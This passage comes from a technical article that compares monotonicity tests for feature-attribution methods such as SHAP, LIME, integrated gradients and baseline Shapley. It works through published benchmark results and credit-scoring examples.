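| history, income, missed | 30, 20, 40: score 0.5 | 45, 5, 40: score 0.5 | 30, 50, 40: score 0.5 |
| history, missed, income | 30, 40, 20: score 0.5 | 45, 40, 5: score 0 | 30, 40, 50: score 1 |
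| missed, income, history | 40, 20, 30: score 0.5 | 40, 30, 20: score 0 | 40, 20, 60: score 0.5 |
| missed, history, income | 40, 30, 20: score 0 | 40, 45, 5: score 0.5 | 40, 30, 50: score 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With conditional averaging, income and history partly substitute for each other, so whichever is added second contributes less, and no order scores above 0.5. With the joint term, income and history strengthen each other, so whichever is added second contributes more. The correct order by Shapley value (income, missed payments, history) then scores 1, but its exact reverse does too.

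A tester therefore has to measure the chance level by scoring random weights on the same model and data. When Liu and colleagues did this, random weights scored between 0.525 and 0.537 in the three experiments below. *IG2* (2024) reports a chance level of 0.458 in a later run on XAI-Bench.

### The XAI-Bench results

The paper's main comparison used a small neural network trained on 1,000 artificial cases. Each case had five features, and every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5. The target was the rescaled sum of sin(x₁), |x₂|, x₃² and e^x₄, so the fifth feature had no effect. Liu and colleagues explained 100 test predictions with each method.

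They also imitated two real datasets, one used to predict wine ratings from 11 chemical measurements and the other to predict the area burned by forest fires from 12 features. For each, they generated normally distributed features with the same correlations as the real ones. For the wines, a nearest-neighbour model gave each artificial wine a rating based on similar real wines. The model being explained was a decision tree in both cases.

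The comparison included SHAP, LIME and four other methods. SHAPR adapts SHAP to correlated features, MAPLE fits a local model to similar cases, L2X picks the features that carry the most information about the prediction, and breakDown splits a prediction into one part per feature. In the table, "score" is the growing-increments score with its standard deviation across trials, and "Shapley" is the correlation between the method's attributions and the true Shapley values.

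| Method | Neural network: score | Shapley | Wine: score | Shapley | Forest fires: score | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.525 ± 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.529 ± 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.537 ± 0.020 | 0.012 |
| SHAP | 0.537 ± 0.014 | 0.810 | 0.549 ± 0.009 | 0.825 | 0.591 ± 0.007 | 0.870 |
| SHAPR | 0.550 ± 0.025 | 0.930 | 0.551 ± 0.009 | 0.945 | not reported | not reported |
| LIME | 0.517 ± 0.022 | 0.711 | 0.547 ± 0.007 | 0.745 | 0.598 ± 0.002 | 0.779 |
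| MAPLE | 0.543 ± 0.026 | 0.530 | 0.520 ± 0.014 | 0.685 | 0.561 ± 0.002 | 0.804 |
| L2X | 0.535 ± 0.022 | −0.014 | 0.522 ± 0.005 | −0.108 | 0.527 ± 0.010 | 0.031 |
| breakDown | 0.562 ± 0.021 | −0.127 | 0.493 ± 0.014 | −0.064 | 0.575 ± 0.012 | 0.105 |

On the neural network, the methods' scores barely differ. SHAP scores 0.537 and L2X scores 0.535, even though SHAP's attributions correlate strongly with the true Shapley values and L2X's do not correlate at all. LIME scores lower than random weights. breakDown scores highest, despite having the worst correlation with the Shapley values. It beats random weights by 0.037, which is about one extra correct pair for every seven predictions, since each prediction has four pairs.

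Chance alone produces swings of roughly this size. For a random order of n features with distinct contributions, the number of growing pairs has a variance of (n + 1)/12. With five features, the standard deviation is √0.5 / 4, or 0.18, for the score of a single prediction and 0.018 for the average over 100 predictions. The paper reports 0.017 for random weights.

The reliability of the small gaps also depends on the number of trials, which the paper gives as ten per experiment in the main text and three in an appendix. breakDown's lead over random weights is about 4.3 standard errors with ten trials but only 2.4 with three, which is weak evidence given that breakDown is the best of six methods. SHAP's lead is at most 1.7 standard errors in either case.

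The test seems to do somewhat better on the simulated datasets. On the forest fires dataset, SHAP and LIME beat random weights by 0.054 and 0.061, well outside the error bars even with three runs. LIME's lead equals two-thirds of a pair out of the 11 pairs in each prediction. On the wine dataset, SHAP, SHAPR and LIME lead by about 0.02, while MAPLE scores slightly below random weights despite a Shapley correlation of 0.685.

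Liu and colleagues attribute breakDown's result on the neural network to its greedy procedure, which chooses the features with the greatest effect on the output "with replacement" and which they consider well suited to this test. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of the test, which adds features without replacement. The wine results are a bigger problem for the explanation. If the procedure suited the test, breakDown should also do well on the wine data, but it comes last, 0.036 below random weights. On the forest fires data it ranks third of six.

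The narrow spread may have a simpler cause. The paper does not specify whether the "most important" features are those with the highest signed or absolute weights, while the increments are always absolute. If the code sorts by signed weights, then for a perfect attribution of an additive model, the test first adds the features that lower the output, starting with the strongest, so their increments shrink. It then adds the features that raise the output, starting with the weakest, so their increments grow. Reversing the sign of every contribution would reverse the order, and each pair of consecutive increments that grew would now shrink. If positive and negative contributions are equally common, perfect attributions therefore average exactly one half, the same as random weights.

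Correlated features and swaps between neighbouring features in the ranking could also pull good methods' scores towards one half, and the published averages can't separate these causes. Scoring the true Shapley values would show how far above chance an accurate method can score on this test. XAI-Bench already computes these values for its correlation column, but the paper's results tables don't include their growing-increments score.

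## Correlating attributions with the effect of losing each feature

When a tester restores features one after another, each increment depends on which features are already in place. The monotonicity correlation avoids this by disturbing one feature at a time and leaving the rest of the input unchanged. It uses a definition that Nguyen and Martínez propose in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, where a feature's importance is proportional to how imprecise the prediction would be if its value were unknown.

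A loss function l, such as the squared difference, measures the gap between the original prediction, y* = f(x*), and the output after a random draw replaces the value of feature i. The average of these losses is eᵢ, and the score is Spearman's rank correlation ρ between the average losses and the absolute attributions. With fᵢ as the model's output when only feature i varies and p as the distribution of the draws,

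eᵢ = ∫ l(y*, fᵢ(xᵢ)) p(xᵢ) dxᵢ

score = ρ(|a|, e)

The loss compares two outputs of the same model, so it doesn't depend on the true label. If there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)], where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks.

For the lender's original rule, squared loss gives a simple result. Let wᵢ be a feature's weight, σᵢ its standard deviation among applicants, and aᵢ its contribution relative to the average applicant. Then

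eᵢ = (wᵢσᵢ)² + aᵢ²

The first term is the same for every applicant, and the second depends on this applicant's value. The table uses the standard deviations from the previous section, 20 for income and 4 for history, and assumes 1.5 for missed payments. The applicant has an income of 60, a history of 8 years and 2 missed payments.

| Feature | Attribution aᵢ | (wᵢσᵢ)² | aᵢ² | Average loss eᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
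| Income | +20 | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| History | +30 | 1,600 | 900 | 2,500 |
| Missed payments | −40 | 3,600 | 1,600 | 5,200 |

Both columns rank income lowest and missed payments highest, so the score is 1. An attribution of +40 for missed payments would also score 1, because the loss doesn't record whether the output went up or down. Attributions of 1, 2 and 3 would score 1 too, because the score depends only on the ranks.

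### The test function

Nguyen and Martínez tried the metric on a function with a known formula:

f(x) = ⅔ e^(x₀ + x₁) − x₃ sin(x₂) + x₂

It has six inputs between 0 and 1, and the last two, x₄ and x₅, have no effect. At the point (0.24, 0.48, 0.56, 0.99, 0.68, 0.86), saliency scored 0.99, gradient times input 0.82, integrated gradients 0.59 and random attributions 0.12.

The paper doesn't state which loss or distribution produced these numbers, but squared loss, uniform draws between 0 and 1, and a baseline of zero for integrated gradients reproduce the scores of all three methods. The table shows the values used to calculate these scores.

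| Input | Real value | Average loss | Saliency | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 0.24 | 0.513 | 1.370 | 0.329 | 0.234 |
| x₁ | 0.48 | 0.181 | 1.370 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| x₂ | 0.56 | 0.002 | 0.161 | 0.090 | 0.304 |
| x₃ | 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.531 | −0.526 | −0.270 |
| x₄ | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₅ | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, all six inputs | | | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
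| Score, x₀ to x₃ only | | | 0.95 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

The loss is largest for x₀. Saliency ranks it joint first, gradient times input ranks it third, and integrated gradients ranks it fourth, behind x₂ and x₃. Nguyen and Martínez argue that the integrated gradients ranking is "incorrect (i.e. not faithful)". They reason that the exponential term contributes more to the output than the other terms, so someone who didn't know x₀ would be less certain of the prediction than someone who didn't know x₂ or x₃.

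### Uncertainty or contribution

That reasoning is sound under their definition of importance, but integrated gradients instead measures how much each input contributed to the change in output from the baseline.

The inputs x₀ = 0.24 and x₁ = 0.48 show the difference most clearly. Swapping their values would not change the output, yet the loss for x₀ is almost three times the loss for x₁, because a random number between 0 and 1 tends to land further from 0.24 than from 0.48. Integrated gradients measures from zero, so it attributes twice as much to x₁ as to x₀.

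The paper's argument is stronger for x₂. Since x₃ is 0.99, the terms x₂ and −x₃ sin(x₂) nearly cancel, so changing x₂ alone hardly changes the output. Integrated gradients still attributes 0.304 to x₂, and −0.270 to x₃. These reflect opposing effects relative to the baseline. Starting from zero, raising x₂ to 0.56 adds 0.56 to the output, and then raising x₃ to 0.99 subtracts 0.526. The 0.304 would mislead a user who wants to know what happens if x₂ alone changes, but not one who wants an account of the whole change from the baseline.

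We can use baseline Shapley to check whether the low score reflects an error in integrated gradients. With a baseline of zero, the exact Shapley values for x₀ to x₃ are 0.237, 0.466, 0.297 and −0.263. They rank the inputs in the same order as integrated gradients, so they also score 0.59. Rejecting integrated gradients because of this score would mean rejecting exact Shapley values too.

The ranking of the methods also depends on what "losing" a feature means. If the tester resets each input to zero instead of drawing random values, gradient times input comes first with 0.94, followed by saliency with 0.81 and integrated gradients with 0.71. Integrated gradients improves but stays last, because this version also changes each input while keeping all the others at their real values.

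The lender's rule gives a starker example. For an applicant with an income of 60, a history of 8 years and the average of one missed payment, the exact contributions are +20, +30 and 0. The average losses are 2,000, 2,500 and 3,600, so the correct attribution gets a correlation of −0.5, while saliency, with its fixed values of 2, 10 and 40, gets 1. Missed payments don't help explain why this applicant's score is above average, but they are the field whose loss would make the score least certain, which is what a clerk who has lost part of the form might want to know.

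Nguyen and Martínez's metric needs no baseline, which they count as an advantage, but the tester has to choose a distribution for the draws, and that choice matters in much the same way. If the draws stay very close to the real value, a feature's loss is roughly its squared gradient times the average squared size of the change. If the changes are also the same size for every feature, saliency gets a near-perfect score almost by construction.

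### One news excerpt

The second experiment used a neural network that sorts news by topic with 89 percent accuracy. Nguyen and Martínez explained its prediction for one excerpt, about men accused of plotting a coup in Equatorial Guinea. They also measured what they call effective complexity, the smallest number of top-ranked words that keeps the average loss below a set tolerance while the other words vary. They then fixed those words, replaced the rest with random words from the dataset, and counted how often the predicted topic stayed the same.

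| Method | Monotonicity correlation | Words to fix | Topic unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.00 | 17 | 77% |
| Gradient times input | 0.35 | 13 | 75% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 6 | 76% |

Integrated gradients needed only six words, including "coup", "equatorial" and "guinea", to keep the prediction about as stable as saliency did with 17. The paper concludes that integrated gradients found the most important group of words but incorrectly estimated the importance of each word.

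Redundant words could produce this pattern without any misjudgment. Suppose a classifier's output is 0.2 + 0.7 × max(a, b) + 0.1c, where a, b and c are 1 if the words "coup", "guinea" and "laws" are present and 0 otherwise. With all three present, replacing only "coup" or only "guinea" changes nothing because the other word is still there. Both words have a loss of zero, while "laws" has a small positive loss. The Shapley values are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.1, and they score −1 even though "coup" and "guinea" together account for most of the output. The monotonicity correlation cannot detect this because it never removes two features together.

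The three correlations are also too imprecise to rank the methods. For n features without ties, random rankings have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). All three methods gave non-zero attributions to 25 words, so the standard deviation is 0.20. The best score, 0.35, is 1.7 standard deviations above zero, and integrated gradients' score is one standard deviation above. Saliency's fall from 0.99 on the test function to 0.00 here is more notable because it suggests that the first result depended on a smooth function whose inputs shared one scale.

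### Local and global versions

*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) splits the metric into a local and a global version. Its attribution method divides the input space into rectangular cells, fits a linear model in each cell, and uses the model's coefficients as the attributions for every input in that cell. Local monotonicity draws a feature's values from the cell that contains the input, while global monotonicity draws them from the feature's whole range. Both use squared loss and uniform draws.

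A feature's local and global losses can differ. If the lender stops rewarding additional income above 55, an applicant with an income of 60 might fall in a cell that runs from 55 to 80. Income then has a local loss of zero, but its global loss is positive because many of the draws fall below 55.

The local version can also penalise a linear model that fits its cell perfectly. Suppose two features have coefficients of 3 and 2, and the cell is 1 unit wide along the first and 4 units wide along the second. For an input in the middle of the cell, the average losses are 0.75 and 5.33, so the second feature ranks higher by loss even though its coefficient is smaller.

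Visani and colleagues compared GLEAMS with LIME, SHAP and partial dependence, which tracks how a model's average output changes as one feature varies. They also measured recall by restricting a model to certain features and checking what share of those features each method ranked at the top. The results below are for a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) and a neural network on a wine dataset. The recall figures are for models restricted to six features.

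| Method | Trees: local | Trees: global | Trees: recall | Network: local | Network: global | Network: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Partial dependence | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| GLEAMS | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Across three datasets, partial dependence had the best monotonicity score in 7 of 12 comparisons. Visani and colleagues attribute this to the method being designed to measure a feature's effect on predictions. The monotonicity metric measures much the same thing, so the two share a definition of importance.

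Partial dependence has the best monotonicity scores but the lowest recall of the features a model uses. Its recall is 0.50 for both models, slightly below the 0.55 that random rankings of the 11 wine measurements would average. A partial dependence curve is flat for a feature that the model ignores, so a ranking based on these curves should put such features last. The low recall therefore looks more like a problem in how the experiment turned the curves into attributions than a finding about the metric.

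### Loss or variance in Quantus

Quantus includes the test as Monotonicity Correlation. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, the test correlates the absolute attributions with "the uncertainty in the probability estimation". This phrase could mean either the average loss or the variance of the output.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, give a formula for the Quantus version. They call the quantity "prediction variance", but the formula averages the squared gap from the original prediction. With s as the model's score for the class, R as the number of draws and x⁽ᵗ'ʳ⁾ as the input after the r-th redraw of feature group t, it is

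vₜ = (1/R) × Σ [ s(x⁽ᵗ'ʳ⁾) − s(x) ]² / s(x)²

This is squared loss. The division by s(x)² (which has a lower limit, to avoid dividing by zero) is the same for every group and doesn't affect the ranks. A variance would measure the gaps from the average of the redrawn outputs instead:

average squared gap = variance + (average redrawn output − original output)²

For the lender, using the variance would remove the aᵢ² column and leave losses of 1,600, 1,600 and 3,600 regardless of the applicant's own values. The exact attribution for the person with two missed payments would then score 0.87 instead of 1. A user can check which quantity a toolkit computes by replacing a feature with a fixed value instead of random ones. Every run then gives the same output, so the variance is zero, but the average squared gap is positive if the output has changed.

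The Quantus version also differs from the original in testing features in groups. As Satkiewicz and colleagues describe it, the metric sorts the features by absolute attribution, divides them into groups of equal size, and redraws one group at a time. It then correlates vₜ with each group's total absolute attribution. Because the features are already sorted, these totals never fall from one group to the next, so the score depends on whether the losses also rise. The score does not detect ranking errors within a group. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, also uses feature groups and describes its quantity as the "relative variance" of the output.

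### Ties, few features and random draws

Features that the model ignores can raise the score substantially. In the test function, x₄ and x₅ have zero loss and zero attribution under all three methods. Without them, the score of integrated gradients falls from 0.59 to −0.40, so its positive score comes entirely from the two unused inputs. The method is right to give them zero attribution, but this doesn't show whether it orders the other four features correctly.

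The score becomes almost meaningless as the number of unused features grows. Suppose an attribution for the earlier loan model, which uses five of its 30 features, correctly gives zero to the other 25. It scores 0.99 on average if it ranks the five useful features at random, and 0.98 if it reverses their correct order.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, described this effect in a dispute over a different test, which compares a network's attributions before and after randomising its weights. Setting the same half of the entries to zero in two lists of 784 random positive numbers raised their rank correlation above 0.8. To correct for this, they left out the pixels whose values equal the baseline, since integrated gradients always gives those pixels zero. They also found that taking absolute values hid real differences. When they kept the signs, the correlation between the attributions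 of the trained and the randomised network fell to zero.

Such pixels can also lower the monotonicity correlation. On an image of a handwritten 1, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel zero attribution. But the network may rely on the space beside the stroke being black, since a bar at the top would make the digit a 7. Replacing those pixels with random shades then produces a loss, and their zero attributions count as errors. Leaving out features with both zero loss and zero attribution removes the inflation without hiding these cases.

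When there are few features, an attribution can easily score high by chance. With three features and no ties, the only possible scores are −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and a random ranking has a one in six chance of scoring 1. The standard deviation of random scores is 0.71 for three features and 0.45 for six, so the 0.12 for random attributions on the test function is consistent with chance. Averaging over many inputs helps, provided the paper also reports the spread. On 1,000 images, one of Satkiewicz and colleagues' methods averaged 0.42 on the network ResNet-50, with a standard deviation of 0.39 between images. The standard error of that average is about 0.01, but the score for any one image could easily be near zero.

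The random draws also add noise. For the applicant with two missed payments, the true losses for income and history are 2,000 and 2,500. If both features follow a normal distribution, the estimated losses come out in the wrong order about 36 percent of the time with 10 draws per feature, about 12 percent with 100, and almost never with 1,000. The wrong order cuts the score of a correct attribution from 1 to 0.5. To allow for this noise when checking their rewritten metrics, the developers of Quantus made 30 random runs per sample and compared the results with statistical tests, according to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms.

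## Whether an attribution rises with the feature's value or its weight in the model

The tests so far hold the input and the model fixed and compare the features with each other. A tester can also follow a single feature while its value changes, or while the model comes to rely on it more. The version that changes the value has four steps:

1. Choose an input, a baseline and one feature.
2. Raise that feature in steps, leaving the baseline, the model and the other features alone.
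3. At each step, run the model and recompute the feature's attribution.
4. Look for steps at which the attribution falls.

An attribution can be correct to fall as the feature's value rises. Under the rule with the joint term, (income − 50) × (history − 5), an applicant with no credit history loses 3 points for every extra thousand dollars of income. Raising this applicant's income from 60 to 70 lowers the score by 30 points and lowers income's Shapley value, measured against the average applicant, from −5 to −10. Such a fall counts against the method only if the model is monotonic in the feature.

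A tester needs to check more than whether the score rises for this one applicant. Suppose the applicant has 4 years of history and the baseline is zero in every field. An extra thousand dollars of income adds 1 point at 4 years of history but removes 3 points at the baseline's zero years. Income's Shapley value averages the two effects, so it falls by 1 point while the applicant's score rises by 1. The attribution is correct, but a tester who looked only at the applicant's own score would wrongly blame the method. For baseline Shapley, the tester needs to check that raising the feature doesn't lower the output at any combination of baseline and real values for the other features. For integrated gradients, the same must hold throughout the region between the baseline and the raised input, because the method also uses points in between.

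### A requirement from cost sharing

Demand monotonicity builds this condition into its definition. Write Aᵢ(x, x′, f) for the attribution of feature i, given input x, baseline x′ and model f. If f is monotonic in feature i, then for every c > 0

Aᵢ(x with xᵢ raised by c, x′, f) ≥ Aᵢ(x, x′, f)

The word "demand" comes from economics. In a cost-sharing problem, several parties each order some amount of a good, a cost function gives the total cost, and a method divides that cost among them. The amounts ordered correspond to feature values, and the shares of the cost correspond to attributions. If a party's share could fall as its order grew, the party could pay less by ordering more than it wanted.

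In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (1999), Friedman and Moulin studied which requirements of this kind can hold together for methods that are additive in the cost function and charge nothing to a party whose demand never affects the cost. Among these, the only methods that satisfy both demand monotonicity and scale invariance (changing the units doesn't change the shares) are those that charge each party the cost it adds when the parties join in some order, or that average over such orders. Baseline Shapley is the equal average over all orders. Only Aumann-Shapley pricing, the economic forerunner of integrated gradients, satisfies scale invariance and sets a single price per unit for interchangeable goods. No method of this type can meet all three requirements, so integrated gradients, which meets the other two, must fail demand monotonicity.

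Sundararajan and Najmi brought demand monotonicity into machine learning to argue for baseline Shapley. They claim that baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies it along with linearity, symmetry, zero attribution for unused features, and invariance to a feature's units and zero point. Their proof rewrites a model as the difference between two non-decreasing functions and treats each as a cost-sharing problem.

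Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, object to carrying uniqueness results over from cost sharing. Cost functions never fall and cost shares are never negative, whereas a model's output can fall and its attributions can have either sign. Their objection concerns whether baseline Shapley is the only such method, not whether it satisfies demand monotonicity, which is easy to prove.

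Let g_S(t) be the model's output with feature i at the value t, the features in S at their real values and the rest at the baseline. With w_S as the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, the baseline Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ w_S × [ g_S(xᵢ) − g_S(xᵢ′) ]

Raising feature i by c changes only the first term in each bracket, so the attribution changes by

Σ w_S × [ g_S(xᵢ + c) − g_S(xᵢ) ]

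If the output never falls as feature i rises, no bracket is negative. The weights are positive, so the attribution can't fall.

The proof relies on a fixed baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the result still holds when averaging over baselines drawn independently of the input, but that conditional averaging can break it. They give the model 100x + y and a dataset with three equally common cases, in which (x, y) is (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). With x at 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the SHAP value of y drops from 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because y is 0 only when x is 1. Learning that y is 0 therefore raises the expected output from 67.3 to 100, and part of that increase is attributed to y because it gives information about x. Someone who saw only these attributions might conclude that raising y lowers the model's output.

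### How integrated gradients can fall

Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, shows the failure of integrated gradients with an example from Friedman and Moulin:

f(x, y) = xy / (x + y)

This is the formula for the combined resistance of two resistors in parallel. The output rises with each input, and its value at the baseline (0, 0) is taken as zero. The gradient for x is y² / (x + y)², which depends only on the ratio of x to y, so it is constant along a straight line from the baseline. Multiplying it by x gives the integrated gradients attribution for x, xy² / (x + y)². Baseline Shapley attributes half the output to each input, because the output is zero whenever either input is missing. In the table, y stays at 1 while x increases.

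| x | Output | Integrated gradients for x | Integrated gradients for y | Baseline Shapley for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.375 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

When x rises from 1 to 9, the output nearly doubles, but the attribution for x falls by almost two-thirds because the line from the baseline changes direction. Diminishing returns alone would not cause this fall, since each extra unit of x still adds something to the output. On the line to (1, 1) the two inputs are always equal, but on the line to (9, 1) x is always nine times as large as y, so increasing x makes little difference at any point. The calculation for x = 9 therefore follows a new path instead of extending the one for x = 1. In baseline Shapley, as Chen notes, the new path includes the old one.

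The range of x values tested also matters. When y is 1, the attribution for x rises until x reaches 1 and then falls, so a tester who stopped at x = 1 would find nothing wrong.

The model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs produces a sharper drop. With a baseline of (0, 0) and the second input at 1, raising the first input from 0.5 to 5 lowers its attribution under integrated gradients from 0.5 to 0. Its baseline Shapley value rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss this model at (5, 1) and find it reasonable to credit the second input with the whole output, because it is the critical variable. (They print baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but the definition gives 0.5 each. A negative value is impossible here because no increment is negative.)

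On many models, the problem never appears. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that the two methods agree on additive models and on models whose interactions are products of features. The lender's rule with the joint term is such a model, so both methods gave income 35 points. Even where the methods differ, both attributions may rise with the feature's value. For the model x₁x₂² with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x₁ a third of the output and baseline Shapley gives it half, and both amounts grow with x₁. Passing the test on a few simple models is thus weak evidence that a method satisfies demand monotonicity in general.

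### The case for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients gives a weaker guarantee. If a feature is above its baseline and the output never falls as the feature rises, its attribution can't be negative, because the method multiplies a positive difference by an average of gradients that are all zero or more. When only one feature differs from the baseline, the entire change in output is attributed to that feature. Chen suggests using this to explain changes over time, with the customer's previous record as the baseline. If the only change is an extra missed payment, the whole increase in risk is attributed to missed payments.

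Chen also argues that demand monotonicity is sometimes undesirable, but the example given doesn't support this. The model is min(0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, 0.3), with a zero baseline. At (1, 1) the attributions should be 0.2 and 0.1. At (2, 2), where the output is capped, Chen suggests that 0.15 each would be fair and says this violates demand monotonicity. But demand monotonicity compares inputs that differ in one feature, and the example changes both. Both methods also still give 0.2 and 0.1 at (2, 2), so the example doesn't distinguish between them.

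A better defence comes from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Their requirement, symmetric monotonicity, concerns the attribution per unit, meaning the attribution divided by the feature's distance from its baseline. Suppose that everywhere between the baseline and the input, the gradient of model G for feature j is at least as large as the gradient of model F for feature i. Then

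Aᵢ(x, x′, F) / (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ≤ Aⱼ(x, x′, G) / (xⱼ − xⱼ′)

Integrated gradients satisfies this because each side is the average of one of those gradients along the same line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that it is the only method to do so if the attributions must also add up to the change in output, be linear in the model and give zero to unused features. Their basic theorem covers smooth models, and a version with an adjusted condition covers common neural networks. They trace the idea to the game theorist H. Peyton Young, who used symmetric monotonicity in 1985 to characterise Aumann-Shapley pricing. For attributions of financial risk rather than predictions, *Explaining Risks* (2025) finds that the corresponding requirement conflicts with the ones for unused features and for the total.

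If F and G are the same model, the inequality compares two of its features. Chen applies this to credit data, where a payment more than two months late should always count for more than one that is one to two months late. Chen calls a model strongly pairwise monotonic if adding a unit to the more serious feature always raises the output at least as much as adding it to the other. An example is

f = log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂)

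where x₁ counts the longer delays and x₂ the shorter ones. The table gives the attributions for a customer with four longer delays and one shorter one, measured against a clean record.

| Method | Four longer delays, total | Per longer delay | One shorter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 2.66 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.19 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Baseline Shapley makes the shorter delay look almost twice as serious as a longer one. The logarithm is steepest near zero, so the first delay on a clean record adds the most. The single shorter delay gets all of that effect in the half of the orders where it comes first, but the four longer delays share it when they come first. Chen warns that customers could wrongly conclude that longer delays matter less.

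The problem comes from adding all four longer delays in one step. If each of the five delays is a separate feature, each longer delay has a Shapley value of 0.79 and the shorter one has 0.74, which is the right order. Sundararajan and Najmi show that splitting features into ever smaller pieces turns the Shapley value of a smooth model into integrated gradients. The two methods therefore differ in what they treat as one step, and a tester who divides a Shapley value by the number of units gets a figure that the calculation wasn't measuring.

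Baseline Shapley ranks the two features correctly per unit when they have equal values and a zero baseline. When the baselines are unequal, both methods can rank the features incorrectly. Chen's example is 4.5x₁ − x₁² + 4x₂ − x₂² at (2, 2). With a baseline of (0, 0), both methods give attributions of 5 and 4. With a baseline of (1, 0), both give 1.5 and 4, or 1.5 and 2 per unit, so the second feature appears more important by either measure.

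### What the test found in a credit model

Chen trained a small neural network on public credit data to predict serious late payment, and examined a borrower with three payments at least 90 days late, one 60 to 89 days late and one 30 to 59 days late. Integrated gradients gave each 90-day delay a lower attribution than the 60-day delay. This can't happen in a model that always treats the longer delay as more serious, so it reveals a fault in the network. Baseline Shapley showed a similar pattern, but that doesn't prove a fault, because the pattern can also appear in a sound model.

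Chen then raised the number of 30-day delays from one to two. The predicted probability of default fell by 0.015, so the network was not monotonic in this feature. The feature's attribution fell under integrated gradients but rose under baseline Shapley. A bank that looked only at the Shapley value would have missed the fault, because that value is an average that includes combinations in which the extra delay did raise the risk. The fall under integrated gradients did not prove a fault either, since such falls also occur in monotonic models. Only the change in the model's output showed the fault, so the tester should record the output at every step along with the attribution.

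Chen also trained a second model with monotonicity and the ranking of the delays built in. For a borrower with two 90-day delays and one 60-day delay, baseline Shapley still attributed more to the 60-day delay than to each 90-day delay. Integrated gradients ranked them correctly.

### When the attributions of a group fall

Developers often add up attributions for related features, such as everything to do with late payments. Demand monotonicity doesn't protect this sum. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, give the model

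f = σ(−10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃)

where σ(z) = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ) turns a score into a probability. The features could be the number of late payments (x₁), the amount overdue (x₂) and an external credit score (x₃), with default as the outcome. The baseline is zero. All three features start at 2, and then x₁ rises to 4.

| Method | x₁ | Late payments (x₁) | Amount overdue (x₂) | Sum of the two | Credit score (x₃) |
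|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| Baseline Shapley | 4 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.17 | −0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

When x₁ rises from 2 to 4, the baseline Shapley value for the number of late payments rises from 0.67 to 0.83, as it must, and the value for the amount overdue falls by twice as much. When x₁ is 2, only the two late-payment features together overcome the good credit score, but when x₁ is 4, the number of late payments is enough on its own, and adding the amount overdue afterwards changes nothing.

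Chen and colleagues call the fall in the sum "absurd", since the borrower's payment record has become worse. The last column makes the fall look less strange. The predicted probability is already almost 1, so the attributions must still add up to about 1. With a worse payment record, the credit score reduces the risk less, and its attribution rises from −0.33 to −0.17. The sum for the group has to fall by the same amount. That sum would still mislead anyone who read it as the total risk from late payments.

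As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose treating the group as a single feature and restoring all its members together. The proof for baseline Shapley then applies to the whole group, because raising any member in which the model is monotonic can't lower an increment. In the example, the group receives 1.00 both before and after the change. The credit score receives zero, because it affects the output only when one late-payment feature is present without the other, and this calculation leaves out those combinations.

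The same approach applies when a late payment becomes more overdue. On real credit data, Chen and colleagues took a borrower with several late payments and moved one from the 30-day category to the 60-day category. The total attribution to the late-payment features fell under baseline Shapley and integrated gradients, but not under the Owen value, which calculates the group's Shapley value and then divides it among the members. The developer has to decide which features to group, and Chen and colleagues recommend grouping those that describe the same characteristic. They don't extend the requirement to late payments combined with income, because one more late payment should not necessarily increase the combined attribution.

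### Changing the model instead of the input

A tester can also keep the applicant the same and make the model rely more on one feature. In cooperative game theory, Young's strong monotonicity (1985) states what should happen to a player who becomes more useful. Let v and v′ be two games, or in this setting the outputs of two models for each set of present features. If

v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

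for every set S that leaves out i, then player i's share in v′ should be at least as large as in v. The Shapley value satisfies this because it is a weighted average of these increments and the weights are the same in both games. The consistency property of Lundberg and Lee is the same requirement for features.

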